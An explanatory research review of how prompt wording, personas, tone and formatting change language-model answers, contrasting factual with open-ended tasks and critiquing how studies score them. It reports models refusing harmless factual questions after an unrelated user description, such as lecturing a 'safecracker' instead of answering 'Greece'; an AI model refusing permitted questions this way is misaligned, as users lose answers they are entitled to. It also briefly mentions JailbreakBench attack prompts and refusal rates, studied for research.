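# Why prompt wording changes open-ended answers more than factual ones

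## What is a prompt intervention, and what makes a task open-ended?

A large language model is a computer program that replies to text, called the prompt, with more text. A prompt intervention is a deliberate change to the prompt, made to see or exploit its effect on the output. Giving the model a role to play, adding a note about tone or rewording the question can each alter the reply. Such changes often leave the accuracy of factual answers nearly unchanged but noticeably alter advice, opinions and creative writing, and there are several rival explanations for the difference.

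Framing is wording that changes how a request is presented without changing the facts or the task in it. An example is adding "Give it to me straight" before "Who wrote Hamlet?" or "Is remote work better than office work?" The answer about Hamlet may shrink from a paragraph on the play to two words, but it will almost certainly still name Shakespeare. The answer about remote work could change in many more ways. A model that would otherwise list the merits of each side and decline to choose might now choose. It might also pick different reasons (commuting time, loneliness, how new staff learn the job), put them in another order, or drop its hedges.

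### How one prompt gives many answers

A model does not look up a stored reply. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling step draws one token according to those probabilities, the program appends it to the text, and the calculation starts again. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole reply. For a prompt x and a reply y made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ:

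p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The output distribution is the set of these probabilities for every reply the model could give. For the Hamlet question, nearly all of the probability goes to replies that name Shakespeare, though in many wordings. For the remote-work question, it may be spread over replies that disagree with each other. Baseline uncertainty is how spread out the distribution is before any intervention. Changing the prompt changes x, so it can change every term in the product.

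One reply from before an intervention and one from after it could therefore differ by chance, because each is a single draw from a different distribution. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured this chance variation in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They gave 12 models 10 versions of a request for uses of a plastic bottle, and ran each combination 100 times. Repeating the same prompt on the same model accounted for about 11% of the variation in how original the ideas were and 34% of the variation in the number of ideas. With only one reply per prompt, a researcher would mistake some of that variation for an effect of wording.

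Setting a model's temperature to zero does not guarantee identical replies. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the likeliest tokens, and at zero the program always takes the likeliest one, so every run should match. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from an AI company, describes 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero, which produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed the physicist's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Both birthplaces are correct, so this difference was only in wording. The replies varied because the number of requests the server handles together changes the order in which it adds numbers. This slightly changes the rounding errors, which occasionally makes a different token the likeliest. Some newer models do not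 offer the setting. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 rejects any request with a non-default temperature, and according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 can do the same. Sampling many times is then the practical way to see the distribution of replies.

### Adding information and changing the presentation

Some interventions give the model information about the task that it could not have known, while others change only the tone, role or framing. People tend to combine the two. *How to Ask the AI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a prompting guide for ordinary users, starts with a bare question about the best time of year to visit Paris. The improved version adds a travel-guide role for the model, the user's love of off-seasons, and a request for simple terms.

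The traveller's love of off-seasons is information that should change the answer, since someone who avoids crowds should get a different month from someone who wants warm evenings. "Simple terms" concerns tone. "Travel guide" is a persona prompt, an instruction that assigns the model a role or identity. If we add all three at once and the recommendation moves from May to November, we can't attribute the change to the role, and the off-seasons remark is the most likely cause. A study of roles or framing therefore has to keep the information in the prompt fixed.

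Roles are the awkward case because a role can itself carry information. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, point out that a user who asks for an analysis from an experienced security engineer is also indicating which criteria and priorities matter and how deep the reasoning should go. They collected real requests in which users had assigned a role and wrote each one with and without the role. They kept the task, output constraints and grading criteria the same, and excluded tasks that depended on the role. This design shows the effect of adding a role, but not how much of that effect comes from the criteria the role implies. It is hard to see how any design could completely separate the role from those criteria.

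The same problem affects framing. "Give it to me straight" can only be about tone when added to "Who wrote Hamlet?", but a model can reasonably read it as a request to pick a side when it's added to the remote-work question, which changes the task a little. Some of the difference between factual and open-ended tasks could come from added phrases acting as partial instructions on the open-ended ones. A rough test for any added phrase is whether it would change a careful human expert's mind about which answers are good.

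### Many acceptable answers, missing information, missing knowledge

A factual task has one correct answer that someone can check against a reference, while an open-ended task has many acceptable answers. Many tasks fall between "Who wrote Hamlet?" and "Write a poem", and Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, divide this range into eight types by how far an answer can be verified. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one right answer, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has about twenty, all checkable. "How many divisors does 196 have?" has one answer but several ways to reach it. "Why is Isaac Newton famous?" can be answered from credible references, but with different emphases. A riddle or a Mother's Day gift idea has no reference to check against. The type of task also determines which differences between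 answers are acceptable, such as the method in the divisor problem, the plot in a story, or the viewpoint in a piece of advice.

A model's answers can vary from run to run even when the task isn't open-ended. The prompt may leave out something the answer depends on, or the model may not have learned the answer, so its output is a guess. Open-endedness, missing information in the prompt, and gaps in what the model has learned can each occur alone. "Name an animal that lives in the desert" has many acceptable answers, although the question is complete and any current model can give several. "How tall is the tower?" doesn't identify the tower. Once the user names it, there is a single answer, which the model may have learned. A question about who won the 1931 chess championship of a particular small town is complete and has one right answer, but the model may not have learned it.

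*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares these cases using 539 matched sets of three questions. One question in each set has a single right answer. Another has several, as when it asks for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third leaves out a key detail, so no reading is more defensible than another. The researchers ran 16 standard methods for estimating a model's uncertainty on five models. The estimates rose when a question had several valid answers and fell when it was vague. The spread of a model's answers does not reveal its cause, because a model that could name either faction looks unsure, while one that has settled on one reading of a vague question looks sure.

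A more direct check is to clarify the question and sample answers again. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), clarification reduced uncertainty most when the problem was an ambiguous question and least when the model lacked the knowledge to answer, which clearer wording cannot supply. On one set of ambiguous questions, Llama3-8B's uncertainty score fell 37%, from 1.869 to 1.176.

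Researchers use "underspecified" inconsistently, which causes confusion. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, define underspecification as leaving out essential requirements so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. Their example is a standing instruction for a travel assistant that sets the task and the tone but doesn't mention whether to warn about visas. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) uses the term more narrowly. It calls a request ambiguous if it has several readings, and underspecified if it states a clear problem but leaves out facts needed to solve it, as when a parent asks for a drug dose without giving the child's weight. Jain and colleagues call "Name one Spanish-speaking country" underspecified, although nothing is missing from it. The broad sense is the most useful for studying prompts. In this sense, an underspecified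 prompt leaves out information that would narrow the answer, such as the instruction or the allowed labels. A related term is "underdetermined", which describes a task whose statement does not settle which of several answers or actions is right. "Tidy up this folder" is underdetermined if it is unclear whether old drafts should go. The owner may still have a firm view, so we can't assume that every choice is acceptable.

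Users often leave things out of their prompts. In the chat logs used in *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026), the share of task requests that name the desired action fell from 62.9% in 2023 to 48.0% in 2025. The context often supplies what is missing, as when a user who has been asking for translations writes only "here is the song". Models can also meet unstated requirements by default. Yang and colleagues tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks and found that in 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement in over 98% of outputs. On average, though, leaving a requirement out lowered compliance by 22.6%.

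A task with many acceptable answers does not always get many different ones. *Generation Space Size* (Yu, Jabbar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the outputs that would be correct for a prompt from those a given model would actually produce. Models can give near-identical replies to creative requests and varied wrong replies to factual ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The 1,250 replies fell into two visible clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver. Open-endedness is therefore a property of the task, distinct from the spread of a model's outputs. Which of the two makes an answer easier to steer is a separate question.

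Most real requests are neither purely factual nor purely open. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort short English queries from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It classed 26,070 as allowing several valid answers and 8,817 as allowing one. Of the open queries, 58.0% involved creative content, 23.6% the explanation of a concept and 22.6% analysis or interpretation, and a query could fall into more than one category. Someone who wants inflation explained to a ten-year-old needs the economics to be right but does not care whether the example involves sweets or football cards. The remote-work question is mixed too. We can check how many hours people save by not commuting, but not whether those hours are worth the lost company. A prompt might change the verdict in such an answer without changing any of the facts.

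### The effect on what?

An answer has several measurable properties, including correctness, stance, tone, length and originality. An intervention can raise one, lower another and leave a third unchanged, so "the effect of a prompt" always means its effect on a particular property.

In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 1,140 open-ended questions to GPT-4o mini, with and without a suitable expert role. An LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) scored the replies out of five. When their best matching method chose the role, expertise depth rose from 3.638 to 3.923, clarity fell from 4.896 to 4.550, and accuracy barely moved (4.054 to 4.005). The average over all six properties also barely moved (4.390 to 4.382), so it doesn't show the changes in depth and clarity. The gain in depth may be partly due to length, since replies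 with a matched role were longer and LLM judges are known to favour longer answers.

A prompt can also change a model's behavior without changing its accuracy score. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports that some prompts changed which evidence a model selected for a claim without improving its final verdict on that claim. If a study scores factual answers for correctness and open-ended answers for tone, part of the gap it finds between them will therefore come from the difference in scoring.

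Four ways of stating the size of an effect recur in this literature. Percentage points are the plain difference between two percentages: if 80% of answers respect a word limit without a persona and 60% do with one, the fall is 20 points. Ji and colleagues report falls of 17 to 30 points in instruction following across eight models, for the same intervention that raised expert depth by nearly 20 points in some of them. (A score that starts at 99% has almost no room to rise, which is a flaw in some studies.)

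Relative change divides the difference by the starting value, so the fall from 80% to 60% is a relative fall of 25%. It suits quantities that are not percentages. For example, Haase and colleagues found that the "thinking" variant of one model, which reasons before it answers, produced an average of 30.1 ideas, 38% fewer than the ordinary variant's 48.3. Relative change can mislead when the starting value is tiny, since a rise of one percentage point, from 1% to 2%, is a relative rise of 100%.

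Cohen's d compares the difference between two averages with how much individual scores vary:

d = (average with the intervention − average without it) / standard deviation

Xiao and colleagues measured a gain of 0.285 in expertise depth, which corresponds to a d of 0.54, or a little over half a standard deviation. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Because d has no units, it allows a rough comparison of effects measured on different scales, such as a five-point rating and a word count.

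The share of variance explained by a factor is the fraction of the variation in a set of scores that is attributed to that factor. In the plastic-bottle experiment, the choice of prompt explained 36.43% of the variation in originality but only 4.22% of the variation in the number of ideas. Both figures come from the same task, models and prompts, so prompts can affect some aspects of an open-ended answer more than others. Haase and colleagues expected the low figure because their prompts did not address the number of ideas. The shares also depend on the experiment's design. The ten prompts ranged from a version with random spelling mistakes to one that gave the model a highly creative persona, and ten near-identical prompts would have explained much less of the variation.

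## How much do prompt interventions change factual answers?

On questions with one right answer, giving a model a role or changing the tone of the prompt usually changes its accuracy by no more than two or three percentage points. Accuracy sometimes falls by ten points or more, mostly in small or older models. Research on prompt formatting has found much larger differences, up to 76 points, but some of that may come from how researchers scored the answers.

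### Giving the model a role

Prompting guides often advise users to open with a role such as "You are a lawyer". Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested this advice on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from law to physics. They tried 162 roles, 112 of them occupations and the rest relationships such as "mother", on four families of models. A later revision of the paper covers newer models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They assigned each role both to the model and to its audience, as in "You are talking to a lawyer". The control prompt contained only the question.

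None of the 162 roles raised accuracy significantly above the control, and a few lowered it. Two of the Qwen models were insensitive to all of them. The lawyer role led to higher accuracy on law questions than the doctor role, but the average advantage of matching the role to the subject was only about 0.4 percentage points.

Roles did change individual answers, though. Picking a role that produced the right answer to each question would raise overall accuracy significantly. Zheng and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which role to use, but most of their methods barely beat picking a role at random, and for Qwen they did worse. Much of the potential gain is probably luck. A model that guesses afresh among four options 162 times will almost certainly be right at least once, but nobody can know beforehand which role will produce the correct guess.

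*Principled Personas* (2025) reports slightly better results for expert roles, which often helped or made no difference and only occasionally did harm. Adding irrelevant details to the persona, such as a name or a colour, was worse and frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models. A colour carries no information about the task, so these drops can't come from the model sensibly adapting to what the user wants.

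### Tone and emotion

A 2025 study attracted attention by finding that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of questions correctly after very rude prompts and 80.8% after very polite ones. The test had only 50 questions, so the four-point gap amounted to two questions. Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, followed up their own result with ten new runs on a 50-question set, and the averages were 82.6% and 82.2%, a gap of only 0.4 points.

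Larger tests also find little effect. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 exam questions in neutral, very polite and very rude versions, ten times each. Rudeness significantly lowered accuracy only in some humanities subjects, and only for the GPT and Llama models. With subjects pooled, the effects shrank and mostly lost significance.

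*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of putting a short sentence expressing one of six emotions, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!", before questions from six benchmarks. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the largest fall among four models was 1.8 points (GPT-OSS with an angry opening, from 94.67% to 92.87%), and the largest gain was under half a point. On medical exam questions, going from "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" made little further difference, and human-written sentences had much the same effect as those written by GPT-4o.

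Paraphrasing the arithmetic problem itself lowered scores more. The "surprise" paraphrases lowered each of the four models' scores by 6.6 to 7.8 points, more than the paraphrases for any other emotion. Because the same batch had the largest effect on every model, the most likely cause is something in the rewritten problems, such as a quantity made less clear, rather than surprise itself. If so, the paraphrases changed more than the framing.

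Accuracy was generally stable except on SocialIQA, a benchmark about people's motives, feelings and likely reactions in everyday situations. There it varied visibly more and in no consistent direction, and the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. Zhao and colleagues suggest that emotional context interacts with tasks that already require reasoning about intentions. An angry sentence before an arithmetic problem is clearly irrelevant, but before a question about how someone felt after an argument, it could be read as part of the story. Like the other benchmarks, SocialIQA has one marked answer per question, but how a person would feel is less clear-cut than the answer to an arithmetic problem.

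Some models are less steady than this on ordinary exam questions. Dobariya and Kumar also tested 570 MMLU questions in seven tones, including gushing flattery and threats to destroy the model if it answered incorrectly. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Flattery | Very polite | Polite | Neutral | Rude | Very rude | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
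| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.9 | 89.4 | 90.3 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 72.6 | 73.0 | 70.9 | 72.5 | 67.0 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1 | 80.3 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 79.8 | 78.0 | 71.2 |

Scores for the last two models, both lightweight versions, vary by 12.5 and 11.1 points. Most of that variation comes from the flattery, the threats and the harshest insults. Between "very polite" and "rude", which covers how most people write, the range is only 2.1 points for Flash Lite and 2.6 for GPT-5-nano. The best tone also differs between models. Threats produced Gemini 2.5 Flash's highest score and GPT-5-nano's lowest. The instructions required a single-letter reply, so a reply that objected to the threat would presumably have counted as wrong even if the model could have answered correctly.

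GPT-5-nano also shows a ceiling effect. It scored above 99% in every tone on the 50-question set, so tone seemed not to matter. On the harder questions, tone lowered its score by 11 points.

### Telling the model who is asking

Users often say something about themselves before asking a question. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether this changes the answers to factual questions. For example, a question about where the biologist Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine might come from a trainee in Aschoff's field or from an aspiring shipbroker. The researchers tested six models on five sets of questions, after removing any questions that looked subjective.

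Self-descriptions that matched the topic usually made little difference to accuracy and sometimes improved it. Unrelated ones lowered accuracy significantly in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and question set. The size and direction of the effect depended heavily on the model. On trivia questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 93.3% with or without the shipbroker-style description, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 went from 92.8% to 92.3%, but the older Claude Sonnet 3 fell from 87.6% to 60.0%.

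PubMedQA, which asks for a yes, no or maybe answer to biomedical research questions, was the worst case, with all six models losing accuracy. Sonnet 3 fell from 40.2% to 18.1%, and even Sonnet 3.5 lost nine points. The filter for subjective questions removed 19.1% of PubMedQA, more than of any other set, so it may be the least purely factual of the five.

Akpinar and colleagues labelled the replies to 2,000 questions on which an unrelated description of the user had changed whether the model was right. In 868 cases the model replied that it did not know. In 206 it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the user, and in 65 it refused on ethical grounds. (A reply could have more than one label.) For example, when a user introduced as a skilled safecracker asked which European country's parliament is called the Vouli, the model lectured the user about illegal activities instead of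 answering "Greece". Many of the lost correct answers were therefore refusals rather than false statements. The user goes without an answer either way, but a refusal is not evidence that the prompt changed the model's factual knowledge.

All of these figures come from prompts that already told the model to be an objective question-answering assistant. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, that instruction cut the relative change in Sonnet 3.5's accuracy from 22.1% to 0.3%, but cut Sonnet 3's only from 89.2% to 57.9%.

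Descriptions of how readily the user believes things had larger effects on Sonnet 3.5. Its accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 31.5% to 16.0% when the user was described as sceptical and to 14.5% when the user was described as credulous. A model might reasonably withhold an unsourced answer from someone who insists on primary documents. In that case, the description is partly an instruction. It is less clear why someone who believes whatever they read would get fewer correct answers.

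### Formatting and the 76-point spread

The best-known evidence that prompts can matter enormously on factual tasks concerns punctuation and layout. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only such things as colons, spaces, line breaks, capital letters and whether the options had letters or Roman numerals. They used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models. Their main prompts included one or five worked examples of the task. They measured the spread:

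spread = accuracy under the best format − accuracy under the worst format

The 76-point spread that people quote for LLaMA-2-13B is the largest one found. With ten formats per task, the median spread across tasks and models was 7.5 points. The spread also tends to grow as more formats are tested, because a new format can widen the range but can't narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least five points on about 17% of tasks. The 76-point spread is about a hundred times the average effect of a persona, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the spread is the gap between extremes that the researchers searched for, while the persona effect is a typical change from a fixed baseline.

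Still, punctuation made a median difference of 7.5 points, more than most changes of tone make, and no format was good in general. A format that beat another on one model also beat it on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In one example from Sclar and colleagues, the better prompt format seems to depend on how answers are scored. The task was to sort short passages by type of stereotype. When they scored the model by which valid label it gave the highest probability, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. They also report results for what looks like the same pair of formats, scored by whether the model's output began with the right label. Under that rule, accuracy was 61.2% with the colons and 33.2% without them. If the better format does depend on the scoring rule, at least one of the rules measures something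 besides whether the model can do the task.

### How scoring can create false sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity found in earlier research comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each.

1. One template ends with "Response:", and the model replies "B".
2. Another asks for the wording "I have chosen option [choice]", and the model obediently replies "I have chosen option B".
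3. A simple scoring program takes the first letter of each reply. It reads B in one case and I in the other, and marks the longer reply wrong.
4. The same thing happens on every question, so measured accuracy collapses under the wordier template, although the model chose the same option each time.

Scoring programs that don't use the reply can make a similar mistake. For multiple-choice questions, Hua and colleagues' rigid method compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options, as Sclar and colleagues did in their main results. Suppose the program compares the letters A to D as possible next tokens. Under the wordier template, nearly all the probability is on "I", because the model is about to write a whole sentence. The program compares only the small probabilities left for the letters. If A has 0.4% and B has 0.3%, it records A, even though the finished sentence would have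 named B. These small probabilities may depend more on which letters are common at that point in a text than on the question.

Free-text answers have a similar problem. NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, is usually scored by word overlap, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks when the reference answer is "50 years". A template that encourages digits will then look better than one that encourages words.

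The alternative is an LLM judge, which gets the question, the reference answer and the model's full reply, and decides whether the reply matches. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, rigid scoring put the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 between 25% and 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005, or half a percentage point. The paper also reports a range of 0.17 under the judge, which is arithmetically impossible with a standard deviation that small over 12 templates. A range of 0.017 would fit. Blind guessing among four options would also score 25%, so a measurement failure is much more plausible than Gemma-2 losing all its knowledge of school science because the instructions were reworded.

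The ranking of models became more stable too. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. GPT-4o mini gave nearly the same results as Gemini 2.0 Flash when used as the judge. Both were checking replies against a known answer, which is easier than rating an essay. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a carefully written program that recognises equivalent expressions gave equally stable results without a judge.

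This reply weakens the case for large formatting effects, but it doesn't refute the 76-point result. Hua and colleagues did include an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose standard deviation fell from 0.141 to 0.018 under the judge. But that is a chat model, and they varied the wording of instructions and the labels on options, whereas Sclar and colleagues mostly used models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and varied the punctuation around worked examples. When Sclar and colleagues scored the text that these models produced, low accuracy tended to go with replies that matched no valid option, with correlations from 0.64 to 0.96. Some of those replies may have been right answers in an unexpected form, which a judge would mark correct. Others may have been rambling, in which case the format did stop the model from doing the task, and a judge should also mark them wrong.

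### Stable averages and changing answers

Better scoring removes much of the variation in average accuracy, but individual answers can still change. Hua and colleagues had three people mark the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Gemma-2 was either right every time or wrong every time on 88% of the questions from SimpleQA, 86% from ARC-Challenge, 68% from MATH, 66% from NarrativeQA and 52% from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. On the other 24 GPQA questions, it was right under some templates and wrong under others. Hua and colleagues present these results as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness, but that is hard to accept for GPQA.

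However, agreement across all 12 templates is a demanding standard. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of differing from the model's usual result on that question, about 54% of questions (0.95¹²) would have the same result on every template. A figure of 52% is therefore compatible with a fairly low rate of change per template. In practice, the changes are unlikely to be spread so evenly, and results may change constantly on some questions and never on others.

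Average accuracy can stay put through all this because gains and losses cancel. Let *g* be the number of questions that go from wrong to right after an intervention, *l* the number that go from right to wrong, and *N* the total. Then:

change in accuracy = (g − l) / N

share of questions whose correctness changed = (g + l) / N

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and a new framing turns 60 right answers wrong and 55 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls from 80.0% to 79.5%, which most researchers would call no effect, yet correctness changed on 115 questions, or 11.5% of them. Neither the change in accuracy nor the 11.5% includes changes from one wrong answer to another. Akpinar and colleagues use McNemar's test, a standard significance test for paired answers. It would not find a significant effect here, because it checks whether *g* and *l* are unequal, and they are nearly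 the same (55 and 60). The framing would barely matter to a company that answers a million questions a day, but it could still change the answer a person gets to one hard question.

Gemini 2.5 Flash may be an example of this. Its overall accuracy varied by only 1.3 points across the seven tones, but Dobariya and Kumar found a significant effect of tone in 39 of the 57 subjects. In the most sensitive subjects, including professional law and formal logic, accuracy varied by 18 to 23 points. Each subject had only ten questions, so those differences amount to about two questions per subject, and another sample could easily produce a different list of sensitive subjects.

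Zhao and colleagues also think that small gains and losses cancel out in their near-zero averages, so they trained a small network to choose the best emotional opening for each question. On five benchmarks, its choices matched or beat the average result of using a single emotion throughout, with modest gains over using no emotion. This seems at odds with the failure to predict the best persona. Perhaps choosing among six emotions is easier to learn than choosing among 162 roles, or perhaps only a small part of the variation between questions is predictable and the rest is noise.

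## Do the same interventions change open-ended answers more?

The same interventions often change open-ended answers more, but the size and even the direction of the difference depend on what researchers measure. Asking for a straight answer removes far more hedging from opinions than from factual answers, mainly because factual answers contain little hedging to begin with. Giving a model an expert role can lower its exam scores and make it refuse harmful requests more often. Among open-ended tasks, a prompt can make ideas much more original, but some properties change less than instructed.

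### Demanding a straight answer

*Demands Are All You Need* (2026), an experiment that a high-school student posted on the forum LessWrong, tried the same added sentences on both kinds of question. Fifty questions were subjective, such as whether remote work is better than office work, and fifty were objective, such as who wrote Hamlet. One version of each question invited the model to share "any caveats or nuances". Another added "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." A third had nothing added. GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered every version once, giving 900 replies. GPT-4o mini then scored the hedging in each reply from 0 (none) to 4 (the reply avoids commitment). The averages were:

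| Question type | Caveats invited | Nothing added | Straight answer demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |
| Objective | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Between the invitation and the demand, hedging fell by 1.95 points on subjective questions and 0.81 on objective ones. The gap between those two changes is the interaction, the extent to which the effect of the prompt depends on the kind of question:

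interaction = (0.43 − 2.38) − (0.00 − 0.81) = −1.14

An interaction this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001). The fall on subjective questions has a Cohen's d of 2.67, more than three times the usual threshold for a large effect. The fall on objective questions is also large, with a d of about 1.2.

The middle column shows where the interaction comes from. Compared with adding nothing, inviting caveats raised hedging by almost the same amount on both kinds of question (0.79 and 0.74). Demanding a straight answer lowered it by 1.16 on subjective questions but only 0.07 on objective ones, a floor effect, because objective answers contained no more hedging to remove. The demand removed 73% of the hedging from subjective answers and all of it from objective answers, so the experiment gives no reason to think that hedging on factual questions is harder to change. The interaction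 may only reflect how much more models hedge on opinions by default.

The nearly equal rises of 0.79 and 0.74 also call for some caution. The scale ranks descriptions, so the step from no hedging to one minor qualifier may not equal the step from moderate to heavy hedging. Some of the objective questions were also less settled than they looked. "How many continents are there?" scored 3 for all three models when the prompt invited caveats, and the right number does depend on which convention you learned at school. One reply about the boiling point of water added that it changes with atmospheric pressure, which is true and arguably useful.

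A bigger problem is that the added sentences explicitly told the models how much to hedge (e.g. "No qualifiers"), which is what the experiment measured. The result is therefore mostly evidence that models follow instructions. Testing tone alone would require wording that sounds urgent without mentioning maybes or caveats.

Each model answered each version only once, so if a hedge disappears from the answer to a single question, either the demand or chance could have removed it. The averages are more reliable because each covers 150 replies and has a random error of well under a tenth of a point. The scoring also adds some noise. A human rater who checked 100 replies gave the same score as GPT-4o mini on 67 of them and came within one point on 92.

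Less hedging doesn't necessarily mean a different opinion. When asked for the best programming language for beginners, one model favoured Python in all three versions. The invitation produced "often depends on their goals" and some alternatives, while the demand produced a flat recommendation. The experiment did not record how often the verdict changed. In one odd case, Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed the demand by replying that eating meat is not ethical, then added that its unqualified answer was misleading. That reply scored 3 for hedging despite its direct opening.

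### Expert roles that help one task and harm another

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested expert personas on exam questions, open-ended requests and attempts to obtain harmful content. They used 12 personas, each in three lengths, from a label of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician", to a description of about 150 tokens.

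Longer personas had larger effects on both benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the shortest personas lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and the longest lowered it to 66.3%. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to trick a model into producing harmful content, a long "safety monitor" persona raised the share of attacks the model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%, a gain of 17.7 points. The five-token version raised it by 8.9 points.

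The open-ended requests came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn tasks in eight categories. An LLM judge scored the answers out of ten. Expert personas raised scores by 0.65 points on extraction (pulling specified facts out of a text), 0.60 on science and 0.40 on reasoning, and also raised them on writing and roleplay. They lowered scores by 0.65 on coding, 0.20 on humanities and 0.10 on mathematics. In one writing task, the model had to write an email asking a manager for feedback on a report. With an expert persona, it added a subject line and three specific questions, and its score rose from 7 to 9. In one mathematics task, the model correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice (35/36) without a persona, but miscounted the outcomes with a mathematician persona, and its score fell from 9 to 1.5.

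The 17.7-point rise in refusals is much larger than the 3.6-point fall on exam questions, which fits the idea that open-ended behaviour is easier to steer but doesn't explain why the changes go in opposite directions. The split between gains and losses doesn't follow open-endedness very closely either. Extraction, which usually has checkable answers, gained the most, while humanities, which includes some of the most open questions, lost a little. Hu and colleagues instead divide the tasks into those that rely on knowledge from pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and those that rely on later training in following instructions.

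The results for individual models are less consistent than these headline figures. The table compares three models, each with its default prompt and with a matching expert persona.

| Model | MMLU accuracy (%) | MT-Bench average (out of 10) | JailbreakBench refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 → 69.0 | 7.56 → 7.53 | 55.7 → 69.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 → 58.4 | 8.74 → 7.16 | 68.4 → 68.4 |
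| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 → 46.3 | 7.23 → 7.46 | 19.0 → 29.1 |

With a persona, Mistral-7B did worse in all eight MT-Bench categories, including writing and roleplay, and its JailbreakBench refusals did not change. Its scores on the open-ended tasks changed more than its exam score, but they fell. Each category has only ten tasks, so the category scores are very imprecise. Qwen's writing score rose from 7.20 to 7.30 with an expert persona, each give or take about half a point. Deleting Qwen's default system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message) without adding a persona raised the score to 8.10.

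Llama's 22-point fall on MMLU is suspicious. Its accuracy on social science questions dropped from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The persona for those questions described "a highly capable and genuinely helpful assistant", which seems unlikely to remove most of a model's knowledge of social science. Hu and colleagues scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D, a method that can record the wrong answer if the prompt changes how the model begins its reply. But they also included five worked examples, which should have made a one-letter reply more likely, so the cause remains unclear.

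The refusal result is more plausible, though small in absolute terms. On the 79 JailbreakBench prompts used, refusals rose from 42 (53.2%) to 56 (70.9%). On two larger sets of harmful requests, Qwen's refusals rose by 4.8 and 2.4 points. The longer safety monitor descriptions also include an instruction to keep "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content", which is close to an instruction to refuse. As in the hedging experiment, the researchers measured a behaviour they had requested in the prompt. The exam also used different personas, so the comparison doesn't test the same intervention on both tasks.

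Two other models, trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, refused almost nothing under any persona. Hu and colleagues think this training erased the models' earlier safety training, leaving nothing for a persona to amplify. But the researchers cut off every reply after 256 tokens, so a model that reasons at length might not have reached a refusal.

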